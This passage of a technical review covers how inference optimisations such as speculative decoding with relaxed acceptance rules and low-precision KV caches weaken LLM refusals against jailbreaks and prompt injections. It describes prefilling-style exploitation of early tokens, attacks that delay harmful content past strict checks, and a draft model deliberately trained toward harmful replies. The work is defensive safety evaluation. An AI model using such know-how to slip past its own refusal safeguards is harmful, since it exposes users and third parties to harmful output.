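Batch-invariant kernels remove the variation that Kadadekar and Khatri measured, but some researchers think that too much determinism makes safety tests misleading. Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic CHAOS*, point out that a language model defines a probability distribution over replies, and greedy decoding reveals only one of them. If a single sampled reply is harmful with probability q, the chance of at least one harmful reply in k samples is

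1 − (1 − q)^k.

If each sample has a 1% chance (q) of complying with the request, the chance that at least one of 16 samples complies is 15%. Greedy decoding of the same prompt may produce a refusal, in which case the test would record no risk.

Joshi and colleagues also give figures, which they describe as simulations, for particular models. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the attack success rate rises from 6% with greedy decoding to 32% when an attacker can choose from eight samples. These figures illustrate the argument but do not add evidence for it.

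Measurements support the basic point. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful questions to five models without a jailbreak. They compared one greedy reply per question with 10,000 replies sampled at temperature 1.

| Model | Questions with a harmful greedy reply | Questions with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 samples |
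|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B look equally safe under greedy decoding but differ by ten percentage points after repeated sampling. The judge's mistakes could inflate the last column. If it wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, it would mark 63% of questions as having drawn a harmful reply. Its error rate must have been lower on Olmo, which reached only 17.9%, but may have been higher on other models' replies.

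Sampling 10,000 replies to every question takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling instead. They alter the model's activations to make harmful replies more common, and sample from the altered model. They then weight each harmful reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. A reply that the altered model gives 100 times as often counts as a hundredth of a reply. This lets them estimate a probability of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples. Researchers could use the same technique to check whether an acceleration makes rare harmful replies more likely.

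None of this is an argument against batch-invariant kernels, because they do not require greedy decoding. A tester can use them, sample 1,000 replies at temperature 1, and record the seed for each one. The tester can then see the rare replies and reproduce any of them exactly. Joshi and colleagues distinguish deliberate sampling from numerical noise. They accept bit-identical output for debugging, regression tests and audits, but object to making it the default for evaluation and deployment.

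Variation caused by server load is also a poor substitute for sampling, because it changes the output only when the top tokens are almost equally likely. If a model gives "Sorry" a probability of 99% and "Sure" 1%, a tester could run greedy decoding 10,000 times on a busy server and never see "Sure", while 10,000 samples at temperature 1 would produce it about 100 times.

Safety tests should match how the public service generates text. If it samples, testers need many samples per prompt at the same temperature, because a persistent user can ask again. Larsen recommends temperature zero (greedy decoding) for safety-critical uses, which removes most of the benefit of repeating a question, but a user can still reword it. Angell and colleagues found that ordinary rewording, with no attempt at a jailbreak, could change the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. Tests of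 a greedy service should therefore try each request in many wordings.

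## Experiments on speculative decoding: refusals, jailbreaks and prompt injection

Under the exact rule, a draft model that complies with harmful requests should have no effect on the target model's refusals. Relaxed acceptance lets some of the draft model's choices change the output. In 2026, Kadadekar found that exact speculative decoding at temperature zero changed fewer than 1% of safety labels. The same year, Zhang and colleagues found that relaxed rules made jailbreaks and prompt injections succeed much more often, while coding and mathematics scores fell only slightly. Kadadekar also looked for published safety results with and without speculation and found only one source, which covered a method designed to change the output.

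### The exact rule at temperature zero

Kadadekar's June 2026 study paired three target models, a 3-billion-parameter Llama and two Qwen models with 3 and 1.5 billion parameters, with smaller draft models from the same families. The 953 prompts included 100 harmful requests, 120 jailbreaks, 198 questions about social bias and 50 about truthfulness. The other 485 tested knowledge and reasoning. Kadadekar ran the models in vLLM with greedy decoding and fp16 arithmetic. The core of the study has 16,783 samples, of which 2,859 (one per prompt and model pair) can be used to directly compare text generated under the exact rule with text from the target model alone.

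The text was identical in 2,592 of these comparisons (90.66%). Kadadekar attributes the differences in the other 267 to rounding. This is plausible, since Koziev and colleagues found that 87% of replies were identical in fp16 on a different system. Ten of the 267 differences changed a safety label, and one changed a capability label. Speculation did not change any target model's refusal rate on the 100 harmful requests, which was 79% for Llama and 97% and 98% for the Qwen models. The Qwen figures are weak evidence, because a model that refuses nearly everything may have few prompts on which a small disturbance could change the outcome.

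The ten changed labels came from 1,404 comparisons on safety prompts, so about 0.7% of safety labels changed. Allowing for sampling error, the true share is probably below 1.3%. A safety rate can't move by more than the share of labels that change, so the average effect on these prompts was probably below 1.3 percentage points, even if every change was for the worse. Kadadekar does not report which changes were for the worse. No one reviewed the ten cases by hand, and in Kadadekar's batching study most of the automatically detected flips turned out to be scoring errors.

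The experiment was too small to detect modest differences directly, so Kadadekar relies instead on equivalence tests with a three-point margin. Of the 27 tests, 25 passed. The other two failed on knowledge and reasoning tasks where both settings scored 100%, because this made the estimated sampling error zero and the formula unusable.

These passes may be unreliable. In a related comparison of fp16 with bf16, Kadadekar lists a rise from 40.8% to 43.5% on the jailbreak prompts as equivalent. With a three-point margin, a difference of 2.7 points can pass only if its 90% confidence interval extends less than 0.3 points above it. Even in the most favourable case, where every changed label went the same way, the interval for 120 prompts would extend at least 2.4 points above the difference, and passing would take almost 8,000 prompts. The calculation may have checked only whether the observed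 difference was below three points, without allowing for sampling error.

That comparison is about number formats, so it is not evidence against speculative decoding. But it means the reported passes are weak evidence by themselves. The count of changed labels is stronger because it uses the paired replies directly.

Kadadekar collected 48,072 further samples, but many of them add little evidence. Half repeat the original tests with two new random seeds, which have no effect on greedy decoding. Another 4,006 come from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, which refused 83.9% of harmful requests with speculative decoding. Kadadekar did not run this model without speculative decoding, so these samples can't show whether it changed the refusal rate.

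### A draft model trained to prefer harmful answers

Kadadekar trained a draft model to behave badly so that any influence from it would be easier to see. The training data were 12,800 pairs of replies from a public Anthropic dataset, in which people had preferred one reply in each pair and rejected the other. Kadadekar swapped the labels, so the training rewarded the rejected replies. On its own, the resulting 1-billion-parameter Llama model refused 2% of harmful requests, down from 93% before this training.

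Kadadekar then used it as the draft model for the 3-billion-parameter Llama model. All 4,006 replies were byte-for-byte identical to those produced with the ordinary draft model. A draft model compressed to 4 bits also gave the same 4,006 replies.

The test is well chosen because a program that let the draft model write some tokens unchecked, as DSD did, should have produced different text with the hostile draft. Under the exactness proof, the draft model should make no difference, so at temperature zero the text should be identical apart from the effects of rounding.

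However, switching draft models changed no replies, which is odd because rounding had changed 9% of them when Kadadekar switched speculation on. Possibly the shapes of the matrices stayed the same. If the draft model always proposes five tokens, the target model processes six positions in every pass, however good the drafts are, and the kernels may then add the numbers in the same order each time. But a worse draft model has more tokens rejected, so its rounds begin at different points in the text. Attention may then group the earlier tokens differently, and a token may occupy a different place among the six. The replies would all stay identical only if neither difference affected the kernels' results enough to change the text.

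Alternatively, the server may have barely used the new draft models, or never loaded them. Kadadekar recorded the acceptance rate for each request, meaning the share of draft tokens that the target model accepted. These rates could settle the question, but the paper doesn't report them. On harmful requests, the target model should have rejected far more of the hostile draft's opening tokens than the ordinary draft's. If the rates differed while the text stayed the same, the experiment confirms that the checking step works, but if the rates were also the same, it probably compared a draft model with itself.

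### Why this was not a test of relaxed acceptance

Kadadekar reports a second set of results for typical acceptance, a relaxed rule that keeps any draft token to which the target model gives enough probability. Only two to four of the 953 labels changed in each model pair. But at temperature zero, the target model's top token has all the probability, so typical acceptance rejects every other token, as the exact rule does.

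The server may not have used typical acceptance. Kadadekar selected the "probabilistic" option, and vLLM's documentation lists only three acceptance settings, "strict", "probabilistic" and "synthetic". vLLM's developers also state that their acceptance routine strictly follows the algorithm of Leviathan and colleagues, which is exact. The "probabilistic" setting never received the probabilities from a separate draft model, and the fix that bedeks proposed was still awaiting approval in May 2026. Kadadekar's two sets of results may therefore come from almost the same procedure. They support the exact rule but provide very little evidence about relaxed ones.

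### Six relaxed rules under attack

Zhang and colleagues published the main test of relaxed acceptance in October 2026. They paired an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with a 0.6-billion-parameter draft model, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with a 1-billion-parameter draft model. Their security prompts were 200 jailbreaks from four public collections and 200 prompt injections, 40 for each of five attack strategies. For comparison, they used 164 programming problems and 200 school mathematics problems. They decoded greedily in batches of 32, with five draft tokens per round. GPT-4o-mini judged whether each attack had succeeded.

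The six rules relax the check in different ways. LossySD adds a constant to the acceptance probability, up to a maximum of 1. In the refuse/comply example, a constant of 0.2 raised compliance from 8% to 18% at temperature 1. At temperature 0, the example's target model always refuses and its draft model always proposes "comply". The exact rule never accepts this proposal, but LossySD accepts it 20% of the time, however low a probability the target model originally gave it.

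FSD measures how far apart the two models' distributions are. If the distance is below a threshold, it accepts whatever token the draft model proposed. Otherwise it draws a token from the target model. In the example, the compliance rate would be the draft model's 50% if the distance is below the threshold, and the target model's 8% otherwise.

MARS is more selective, since it accepts a token only if it is the target model's first choice, or its second choice with a similar logit. The other three rules are BiLD, SpecCascade and FLy. BiLD accepts a confident draft if the target model gives it at least a minimum probability, and SpecCascade uses a rule to decide when to rely on the draft model.

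Zhang and colleagues report most results as retention:

retention = (score − draft model's score) / (target model's score − draft model's score).

Retention runs from 0, where a system performs like the draft model, to 1, where it performs like the target model. For attacks, the score is the share of attacks that fail. Qwen's average retention across the six rules, with a range of settings for each, was 0.744 on the attacks and 0.905 on programming and mathematics. Llama's was 0.719 on the attacks and 0.866 on programming and mathematics.

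The contrast is larger than it appears in these figures, because the draft and target models are 70 to 81 percentage points apart on the attacks but only 27 to 46 points apart on the other tasks. The same loss of retention therefore means a larger change in the attack results. The table converts retention back into the original scores, in percent.

| Test | Models | Draft model alone | Target model alone | Exact rule | Relaxed rules, average |
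|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks that failed | Qwen | 19.5 | 89.5 | 90.8 | 74.2 |
| Jailbreaks that failed | Llama | 10.5 | 91.5 | 84.1 | 65.7 |
| Prompt injections that failed | Qwen | 3.0 | 82.0 | 75.3 | 58.3 |
| Prompt injections that failed | Llama | 6.0 | 83.0 | 81.7 | 64.1 |
| Programming problems solved | Qwen | 39.6 | 85.4 | 83.0 | 79.6 |
| Programming problems solved | Llama | 42.7 | 70.1 | 68.3 | 65.0 |
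| Mathematics problems solved | Qwen | 50.0 | 93.0 | 93.0 | 90.1 |
| Mathematics problems solved | Llama | 41.0 | 82.0 | 81.0 | 78.5 |

The relaxed rules raised the attack success rate by 17 to 18 percentage points over the exact rule in all four cases, but lowered the share of problems solved by only about three points. A developer who tested a relaxed rule only on coding and mathematics would probably have considered it harmless.

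The draft models' weak resistance to attacks explains part of this. On their own, they resisted at most 20% of the jailbreaks and 6% of the prompt injections, so they made many bad proposals that the relaxed rules could accept. A draft model with better safety training would presumably do less damage, but Zhang and colleagues did not test one.

The averages also cover settings from strict to very permissive. As Zhang and colleagues made a rule accept a larger share of draft tokens, resistance to attacks often began to fall at around 0.3, whereas programming and mathematics scores often didn't fall until about 0.7. Resistance also differed widely between rules. Qwen resisted 89% of jailbreaks under MARS, about the same as the target model alone, but only 59% under SpecCascade. Under FSD, Qwen resisted 84% and Llama 60%, so good results with one pair of models don't guarantee good results with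 another.

Larger target models had the same problem. On jailbreaks, average retention was 0.727 for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and 0.571 for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Zhang and colleagues also ran AgentDojo, a test in which an agent completes tasks while reading text that contains injected instructions. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen model completed 26.4% of tasks on its own and about 21% under the relaxed rules.

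### Where the extra speed comes from

With the exact rule, speculative decoding made Qwen 1.05 times as fast on jailbreaks, and the relaxed rules raised this to 1.54. For Llama, the speedup rose from 1.33 to 1.74. On ordinary tasks, the relaxed rules added much less speed. On mathematics, Qwen's speedup rose from 1.81 to 1.82 and Llama's from 1.76 to 1.85. On programming, Qwen's rose from 1.65 to 1.76 and Llama's stayed at 1.85.

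Speculative decoding is slow when the draft and target models favour different tokens, as happens on a jailbreak when the draft model complies and the target model refuses. The exact rule takes time to reject the draft model's compliant tokens. A relaxed rule saves much of that time, but partly by accepting some of those tokens. With these models, a relaxed rule would weaken refusals and add very little speed for a service whose users mostly ask ordinary questions.

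Operators normally have to opt in to this trade-off. vLLM's default setting is "strict", and Zhang and colleagues had to add their own code to vLLM to measure the runtime overhead of their modified rules.

### Why the opening tokens matter most

*Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding* (Wang, Zhu and Cheng, 2025) describes a weakness called shallow safety alignment, in which many models' refusals depend mainly on the first few words of the reply. A model that begins its reply to a harmful request with "I cannot" will usually go on to refuse, but the same model is likely to provide the harmful content if the reply already begins with "Sure". In a prefilling attack, the attacker exploits this by writing the beginning of the reply. If a relaxed acceptance rule accepts "Sure" from the draft model, the target model also continues a reply that begins with "Sure", even though no one has tampered with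 it.

The draft and target models also tend to disagree most at the beginning of a reply. Zhang and colleagues estimated the total variation distance between the relaxed output and the target model's distribution at each position, and found that it was largest for the first few tokens and then shrank quickly. Wang and colleagues saw a related pattern when they used a small safety-trained model to draft for a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. The system accepted fewer drafts on harmful requests than on mathematics problems, and the gap was clearest early in the reply. Once a reply has begun as a refusal or an answer, both models condition on that opening, so they are more likely to agree on what comes next.

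The drift bound multiplies the distance at each position by how much the token chosen there affects the final score. On attacks, both are high at the start, so a few early tokens account for most of the possible drift.

Reasoning models write out a long passage of working, often called thinking, before they reply. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) reports that the choice between refusing and complying is already strongly encoded at the beginning of the thinking, and that later thinking often has little influence on it. *First Token Matters* (2026) describes cases in which a reasoning model's refusal collapses as generation begins, even though its internal state still contains some sign that the request is harmful.

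This matters for serving programs that relax the check only during thinking. Modular's *SpeculativeConfig* documentation lists such an option, which is off by default. If the first few thinking tokens determine whether the model refuses, this option relaxes the check where a wrong token could do the most harm. A safer version would relax the check only after those tokens and return to the exact rule when the reply begins.

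### Checking the early tokens strictly

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, SecureSD, applies the exact rule to the first L tokens of the reply and a relaxed rule to the rest. The table shows the percentage of attacks that failed, averaged over the six relaxed rules and converted from retention as before.

| Tokens checked exactly | Jailbreaks, Qwen | Jailbreaks, Llama | Prompt injections, Qwen | Prompt injections, Llama |
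|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74 | 66 | 58 | 64 |
| First token | 93 | 69 | 67 | 72 |
| First 4 tokens | 94 | 92 | 75 | 75 |
| First 8 tokens | 94 | 92 | 76 | 75 |
| All (exact rule) | 91 | 84 | 75 | 82 |

Checking one token exactly was enough to restore Qwen's resistance to jailbreaks, while Llama required four. This agrees with the measured distances, which fell more slowly over the opening tokens for Llama than for Qwen. An operator would therefore have to choose L separately for each pair of models. Zhang and colleagues suggest testing several values on a small set of prompts, or using a larger L if no suitable prompts are available.

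SecureSD reduced speed only slightly. With four tokens checked exactly, the average speedup on jailbreaks did not change for Qwen and fell by 0.008 for Llama. With eight, it fell by about 0.05 for both. Zhang and colleagues also tried moving gradually from the exact rule to the relaxed one, which gave about the same protection but was slower. SecureSD slowed the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model more, lowering its speedup on jailbreaks from 1.99 to 1.75.

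An attacker who knows about SecureSD might try to delay the harmful part of the reply until the strict checks have ended. Zhang and colleagues tested this, with L set to 12, using 200 prompt injections that told the model to repeat the original question first. Qwen resisted 62.5% of these attacks on its own, 41.5% with the relaxed rules and 60.5% with SecureSD. Llama resisted 58%, 36% and 55%, respectively.

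These results are encouraging, but the attack may not have worked as intended. If both models had spent the first 12 tokens repeating the question, strict checks on those tokens would have changed little. The large recovery suggests that in many cases the models diverged within those tokens. An attack that reliably keeps the models in agreement until the strict checks end would be a harder test. The reviewers who accepted the paper also called its evaluation of such attacks limited.

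A simpler remedy is to use the exact rule throughout. On programming and mathematics, its speedup was at most 0.11 below SecureSD's, and in two of the four cases the difference was less than 0.01. SecureSD is faster mostly on attack prompts, where few operators would care about speed.

Other designs use speculative decoding to make the output safer than the target model's own. Wang and colleagues let a safety-trained draft model steer the target model when the two disagree often, and *SafeSpec* (2026) adds a safety classifier to the checking pass and rewrites passages that it flags. Both methods deliberately change the output distribution, so they need their own safety tests, including tests for wrongful refusals. *SafeSpec* reports a wrongful refusal rate of 10% for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model.

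### What to make of the exact rule's lower scores

In Zhang and colleagues' results, speculative decoding with the exact rule doesn't always match the target model's safety scores. Llama resisted 84.1% of jailbreaks with the exact rule and 91.5% without speculation, and Qwen resisted 75.3% of prompt injections with the rule and 82.0% without speculation. The other six differences range from a loss of 2.4 points to a gain of 1.3. At temperature zero, only rounding should make the text differ, so the two large differences need an explanation.

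Llama's loss is about 15 of the 200 jailbreaks. If the two scores came from independent samples of prompts, a gap that large would arise by chance about 2% of the time, and at least one such gap would appear in eight comparisons roughly one time in six. But both runs used the same prompts, so the number of changed labels matters more. If changes were equally likely in either direction, a net loss of 15 would be unusual unless at least about 60 of the 200 labels (30%) had changed. Kadadekar saw about 0.7% of safety labels change.

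Zhang and colleagues' set-up would have produced more changes than Kadadekar's. They used batches of 32, and jailbreaks may leave a model closer to a tie between refusing and complying than plain harmful requests do. Their judge was a language model, and Larsen found that such a judge can give different labels to identical text. Even so, 60 changes in 200 would be a lot. A fault in the decoding program is also possible. Zhang and colleagues do not say how often the exact rule reproduced the target model's text, which would help distinguish these explanations.

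SecureSD's results suggest that exact speculative decoding did not cause Llama's lower resistance to jailbreaks. Llama resisted 92% of jailbreaks when only the first four tokens were checked exactly, and 84.1% when every token was. There is no obvious reason why stricter checks on the later tokens should make jailbreaks easier, so the lower figure more likely reflects noise or a fault in that run.

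It therefore seems reasonable not to interpret differences of up to about seven points in this study. The losses under relaxed acceptance rules are more than twice that size. They appear with both model families and both kinds of attack, and strict checks on a few opening tokens remove most of them. These results are strong evidence that relaxed acceptance weakens resistance to attacks. The evidence that exact acceptance does so is weak, and Kadadekar's low count of changed labels suggests that it does not, though that count comes from smaller models and mostly easier prompts.

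### Sampling and other ways of drafting

Neither study measured refusals under the exact rule at temperatures above zero, although many services sample their replies. Kadadekar makes no claim about sampling. Zhang and colleagues varied the temperature from 0 to 1, but report only how much SecureSD improved on the relaxed rules. It improved retention on jailbreaks by between 0.238 and 0.274 at every temperature, so relaxed rules do damage under sampling as well as under greedy decoding.

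The proof covers sampling, so the remaining doubt is about bugs in the code that a greedy test can't find. An experiment to look for them wouldn't have to be large if they had a big effect. In the refuse/comply example, about 180 sampled replies under each setting would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise in compliance from 8% to 18%, but detecting a rise from 8% to 9% would take many thousands.

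Popular drafting methods that don't use a separate small model also lack refusal tests. *Speedbumps* (2026) classifies several by acceptance rule. The EAGLE methods, which draft from the target model's internal features, use exact sampling. Medusa and Hydra, which add prediction components to the target model, use typical acceptance when they sample, and this does not preserve the target distribution. Suppose typical acceptance in the refuse/comply example kept any token with a target probability of at least 5%. It would accept "comply" every time the draft model proposed it, and at least half of the replies would comply instead of 8%. At temperature zero the same system would always refuse, so a greedy test would not reveal the problem.

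Multi-token prediction, in which a model drafts several of its own future tokens, and EAGLE are both exact if the program checks the drafts with the exact rule. However, Zhang, Dey and colleagues found mismatches in SGLang with EAGLE that rounding did not fully explain, and it is unknown whether any of them were changed refusals. Operators may also combine exact speculation with a quantized cache. The exact rule then preserves the target model's distribution with that cache, including any weakening of its refusals.

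## Experiments on low-precision caches and quantized attention

No exactness proof covers KV-cache quantization or quantized attention, so researchers have to measure their effect on refusals. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou measured it for the cache in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, published in June 2026. Some of the models they tested kept almost every refusal with a 3-bit cache, while one began to fail at 6 bits. Work on quantized attention is mostly about speed and numerical error.

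### How a shared scale erases small values

Uniform quantization rounds each number to the nearest point on an evenly spaced grid. A grid with b bits has 2ᵇ points, so the gap between neighbouring points, called the scale, is

scale = (largest value − smallest value) / (2ᵇ − 1).

The server stores only the number of the grid point, which at 4 bits is an integer from 0 to 15. It recovers an approximate value by subtracting an offset from this integer and multiplying the result by the scale.

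Each position in a key or value vector is called a channel, and a few outlier channels usually span a much wider range than the rest. Suppose one channel runs from −50 to 50 and another from −0.5 to 0.5. If they share a 4-bit grid, its steps are 100/15, or about 6.7, so every number in the second channel rounds to zero. With its own scale, the second channel would have steps of about 0.067.

| Scaling | Numbers that share a scale | Damage from an outlier channel |
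|---|---|---|
| Per-tensor | All the keys, or all the values, in a layer | Affects every number in the layer |
| Per-token | All channels of one token | Affects the token's other channels |
| Grouped | A block of channels, often 64 | Stays within the block |
| Per-channel | One channel | Stays within the channel |

Finer scaling takes more memory because the server has to store the scales too. A 16-bit scale and a 16-bit offset for every 64 numbers add half a bit to each number, so a 4-bit cache takes 4.5 bits per number. KIVI, a widely deployed quantizer, scales keys per channel and values in groups of 32.

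### Refusals lost at each precision

Xu and colleagues tested eleven models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters on 1,894 prompts from five test sets. They rounded the keys and values as each model produced them and kept the weights at 16 bits. All the main runs used greedy decoding. WildGuard, a classifier with 7 billion parameters, labelled each reply as a refusal or compliance and agreed with human reviewers on 94% of a sample of 200.

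Their main measure is the share of the original model's refusals that turn into compliance. The table gives this share for AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, followed by the model's perplexity divided by its perplexity with a 16-bit cache. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text. A perplexity of 5 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens.

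| Model | 8 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.2% / 1.06 | 90.3% / 6,900 | 80.6% / 10,700 | 80.2% / 8,110 |
| Mistral-7B | 2.7% / 1.00 | 15.2% / 1.03 | 17.1% / 1.35 | 80.2% / 27 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 1.3% / 1.00 | 5.4% / 1.03 | 20.1% / 1.26 | 83.1% / 42 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.6% / 1.00 | 4.8% / 1.19 | 43.7% / 4.9 | 98.0% / 146 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 0.0% / 1.00 | 3.7% / 1.09 | 51.6% / 9.1 | 85.5% / 13,800 |
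| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.2% / 1.00 | 0.8% / 1.12 | 1.7% / 4.8 | 58.1% / 254 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.0% / 1.00 | 0.2% / 1.02 | 0.8% / 1.52 | 91.8% / 335 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 0.0% / 1.00 | 0.2% / 1.10 | 1.2% / 3.6 | 98.4% / 2,680 |

Qwen-2.5-7B was by far the most fragile. On a smaller set of harmful requests, it lost 5 of its 18 refusals at 6 bits and 15 at 5 bits. Gemma-2-9B, which is about the same size, lost less than 1% of its refusals at 3 bits but 91.8% at 2 bits. Developers therefore can't assume that a bit width that is safe for one model is safe for another.

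Operators compress the cache mainly to handle long texts, so Xu and colleagues also put 512 to 8,192 tokens of encyclopedic filler before the requests. Qwen's losses at 4 bits were severe at every length. Mistral's ranged from 1.5% to 13.8% with no steady trend, though a moderate trend would be hard to see with only about 63 refusals at each length.

These runs simulated a low-precision cache. To test a real server, Xu and colleagues ran Qwen-2.5-7B in vLLM with its two 8-bit floating-point (FP8) cache formats. With a 16-bit cache, the model refused 99 of 100 AdvBench requests. With the e4m3 format, which has 4 exponent bits and 3 mantissa bits, it complied with 7 of those 99 requests (7.1%, with a 95% interval from 3.5% to 13.9%). With the e5m2 format, which has one fewer mantissa bit, it complied with 30 of them (30.3%).

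Both formats did far worse than the simulated uniform 8-bit grid, with which the same model lost 0.2% of its refusals on the full set. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the formats' short mantissas. The e4m3 format has steps of 32 between 256 and its largest value, 448, whereas a uniform 8-bit grid from 0 to 448 has steps of 1.8. The coarser steps would harm Qwen's outlier channels most.

The FP8 result matters more in practice than the 2-bit and 3-bit results because FP8 caches are a standard option. But it comes from only one model, the most fragile of the eleven.

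### Whether perplexity hid the damage

Xu and colleagues argue that the loss of refusals is silent, meaning that perplexity still looks normal. Their figures support this less well than their abstract suggests.

The damage to Qwen-2.5-7B was general, and an ordinary quality test would have caught it. At 6 bits, its perplexity rose from 6.52 to 1,803, a 277-fold increase (the paper's text mistakenly gives the ratio as 1,803). The share of prompts on which it followed every formatting instruction in a standard test fell from 69.5% to 59.9% at 8 bits and 16.8% at 6 bits. At 8 bits the model lost only one refusal in about 500, so its ordinary ability degraded before its refusals did.

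It is also unclear what "compliance" means for a model in this state. At 4 bits, Qwen was scored as complying with 90% of the harmful requests in AdvBench and refusing 97.2% of the harmless ones in XSTest, a set of safe questions that resemble dangerous ones. A coherent model is unlikely to behave this way, so the classifier was probably labelling text that made little sense. If so, few of those replies would have helped someone cause harm.

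Mistral-7B is the main example of silent loss, since it lost 15.2% of its refusals at 4 bits while its perplexity rose by only 3%. But that figure includes only changes from refusal to compliance. Mistral-7B refused 328 requests with the 16-bit cache and 322 with the 4-bit cache, so if it stopped refusing 50 requests, it must have started refusing 44 that it used to answer. A split of 50 to 44 is no evidence that quantization favoured compliance. Mixtral-8x7B, a larger model from the same company, lost 40 refusals at 4 bits and gained 40.

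Before its cache is rounded, Mistral refuses only 63% of AdvBench requests, whereas most of the other models refuse over 90%. Many of these requests therefore probably fall near Mistral's line between refusal and compliance, where a small disturbance is enough to change the response. When Xu and colleagues rounded only one of the 32 layers of its cache, at least 3.7% of its refusals flipped, whichever layer they chose. The 15.2% figure therefore measures how unstable Mistral's refusals are. The model's overall rate of compliance with harmful requests barely changed.

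Yi-1.5-9B is a better example. At 4 bits it lost 26 refusals and gained 8, an imbalance that would arise by chance only about three times in a thousand, while its perplexity rose by just 3%. However, on HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, Yi refused slightly more often at 4 bits than before. At 3 bits, its refusal rate fell on both sets, from 91.9% to 74.6% on AdvBench and from 44.1% to 33.4% on HarmBench, and its perplexity rose by 26%. An operator who checked only perplexity and accepted that rise would have missed the large drop in refusals.

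The one-directional measure also misses models that become too cautious. Llama-3.1-8B lost only 1.7% of its AdvBench refusals at 3 bits, but it wrongly refused 30.4% of XSTest's harmless questions, up from 7.6%, and its perplexity was almost five times as high. At 2 bits, all eleven models both refused more harmless questions and complied with more dangerous ones.

Quantizing a model's weights, a separate technique, has produced clearer cases of reduced safety. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) found that refusal rates for harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points in 7 of 11 models with 4-bit weights, while text quality held steady. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto, 2026) also measured consistent losses of safety, but describes earlier results on weight quantization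 as inconclusive.

### Why some models fail sooner than others

Xu and colleagues offer a geometric explanation. They cite earlier research that found that whether a model refuses depends on a few directions in its activation space. Perplexity, by contrast, depends on the whole space. If the signal in the refusal directions is weak, noise can overwhelm it while leaving most of the model's other information intact.

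Suppose the signal has an average squared strength of 1 per direction, but only 0.01 in the refusal direction. If rounding adds noise of 0.001 in every direction, the signal is 1,000 times the noise on average but only 10 times the noise in the refusal direction, which would make that direction 100 times as vulnerable. The paper's abstract states that safety features are 100 to 1,000 times more vulnerable than the full space. Xu and colleagues assumed this factor because it would account for the gap between perplexity and refusals, and they did not measure it.

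They measured where the damage occurs by rounding one layer at a time to 3 bits. In Qwen-2.5-7B, rounding only the first layer removed 82.9% of AdvBench refusals and rounding only the last removed 56.3%, while rounding any other layer removed at most 1.6%. In Mistral, rounding the most sensitive layer removed 22.3%, and 11 of the 32 layers each led to a loss of more than 10%. All 465 of Qwen's flipped replies at 4 bits departed from the original at the first token, whereas Mistral's did so at the eighth token on average.

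The keys are much more sensitive than the values. With 4-bit keys and 16-bit values, Qwen lost 92.2% of its refusals, and with the precisions swapped it lost 0.6%. Key-only rounding accounted for at least three-quarters of the damage in most of the other models too, though several had very few flips to attribute. Keys tend to contain the larger outliers, and an error in a key changes an attention score, which the softmax then exponentiates. An operator who can store only one of the two at higher precision should probably choose the keys.

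Rounding across all channels does the most harm when the information behind refusals is in channels with small values that share a scale with an outlier. In that case, giving each channel its own scale should help a lot. In other models, the outlier channels hold some of this information. Qwen seems to be one of these models, because rounding the 5% of channels with the largest values in its first layer removed 16.1% of refusals, while rounding a random 5% removed none.

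The model stops refusing a request when the noise exceeds that request's margin, the distance between the model's internal state and the point at which it would comply. If most requests have similar margins, their refusals fail at about the same noise level, which would explain why the collapse is sudden. Moving from 3 bits to 2 cuts the number of steps on the grid from seven to three, so the noise more than doubles. In Gemma, this was enough to eliminate nearly every refusal.

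### Choosing a repair

To choose a remedy for a given model, Xu and colleagues propose a diagnostic called Per-Channel Reduction (PCR). The developer first rounds each layer separately to find the one where rounding flips the most refusals, and counts how many other layers are sensitive. At the worst layer, the developer then compares one shared scale with a separate scale for each channel:

PCR = 1 − (flip rate with per-channel scales) / (flip rate with a shared scale).

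In Mistral's worst layer, separate scales reduced the flip rate from 34.2% to 7.9%, a PCR of 77%. Qwen's rate fell from 68.8% to 31.2%, a PCR of 55%. A high PCR suggests finer scales will protect refusals. If the PCR is low, the developer should keep the most sensitive layers in 16 bits. The whole procedure takes about 35 minutes on a GPU and needs no retraining.

| Model and cache | Remedy | Refusals lost before | Refusals lost after |
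|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B, 4 bits | First 2 layers in 16 bits | 90.3% | 1.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B, 2 bits | Groups of 64 | 91.8% | 2.7% |
| DeepSeek-7B, 3 bits | Groups of 64 | 51.6% | 7.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, 3 bits | First 15 layers in 16 bits | 43.8% | 6.9% |
| Mistral-7B, 4 bits | Groups of 64 | 15.2% | 7.3% |

The effect of a remedy can depend heavily on the model. Quantizing in groups of 64 restored Gemma's refusals, but Qwen still lost 88.2% of its own. Keeping the early layers at 16 bits worked for Qwen but not for Gemma.

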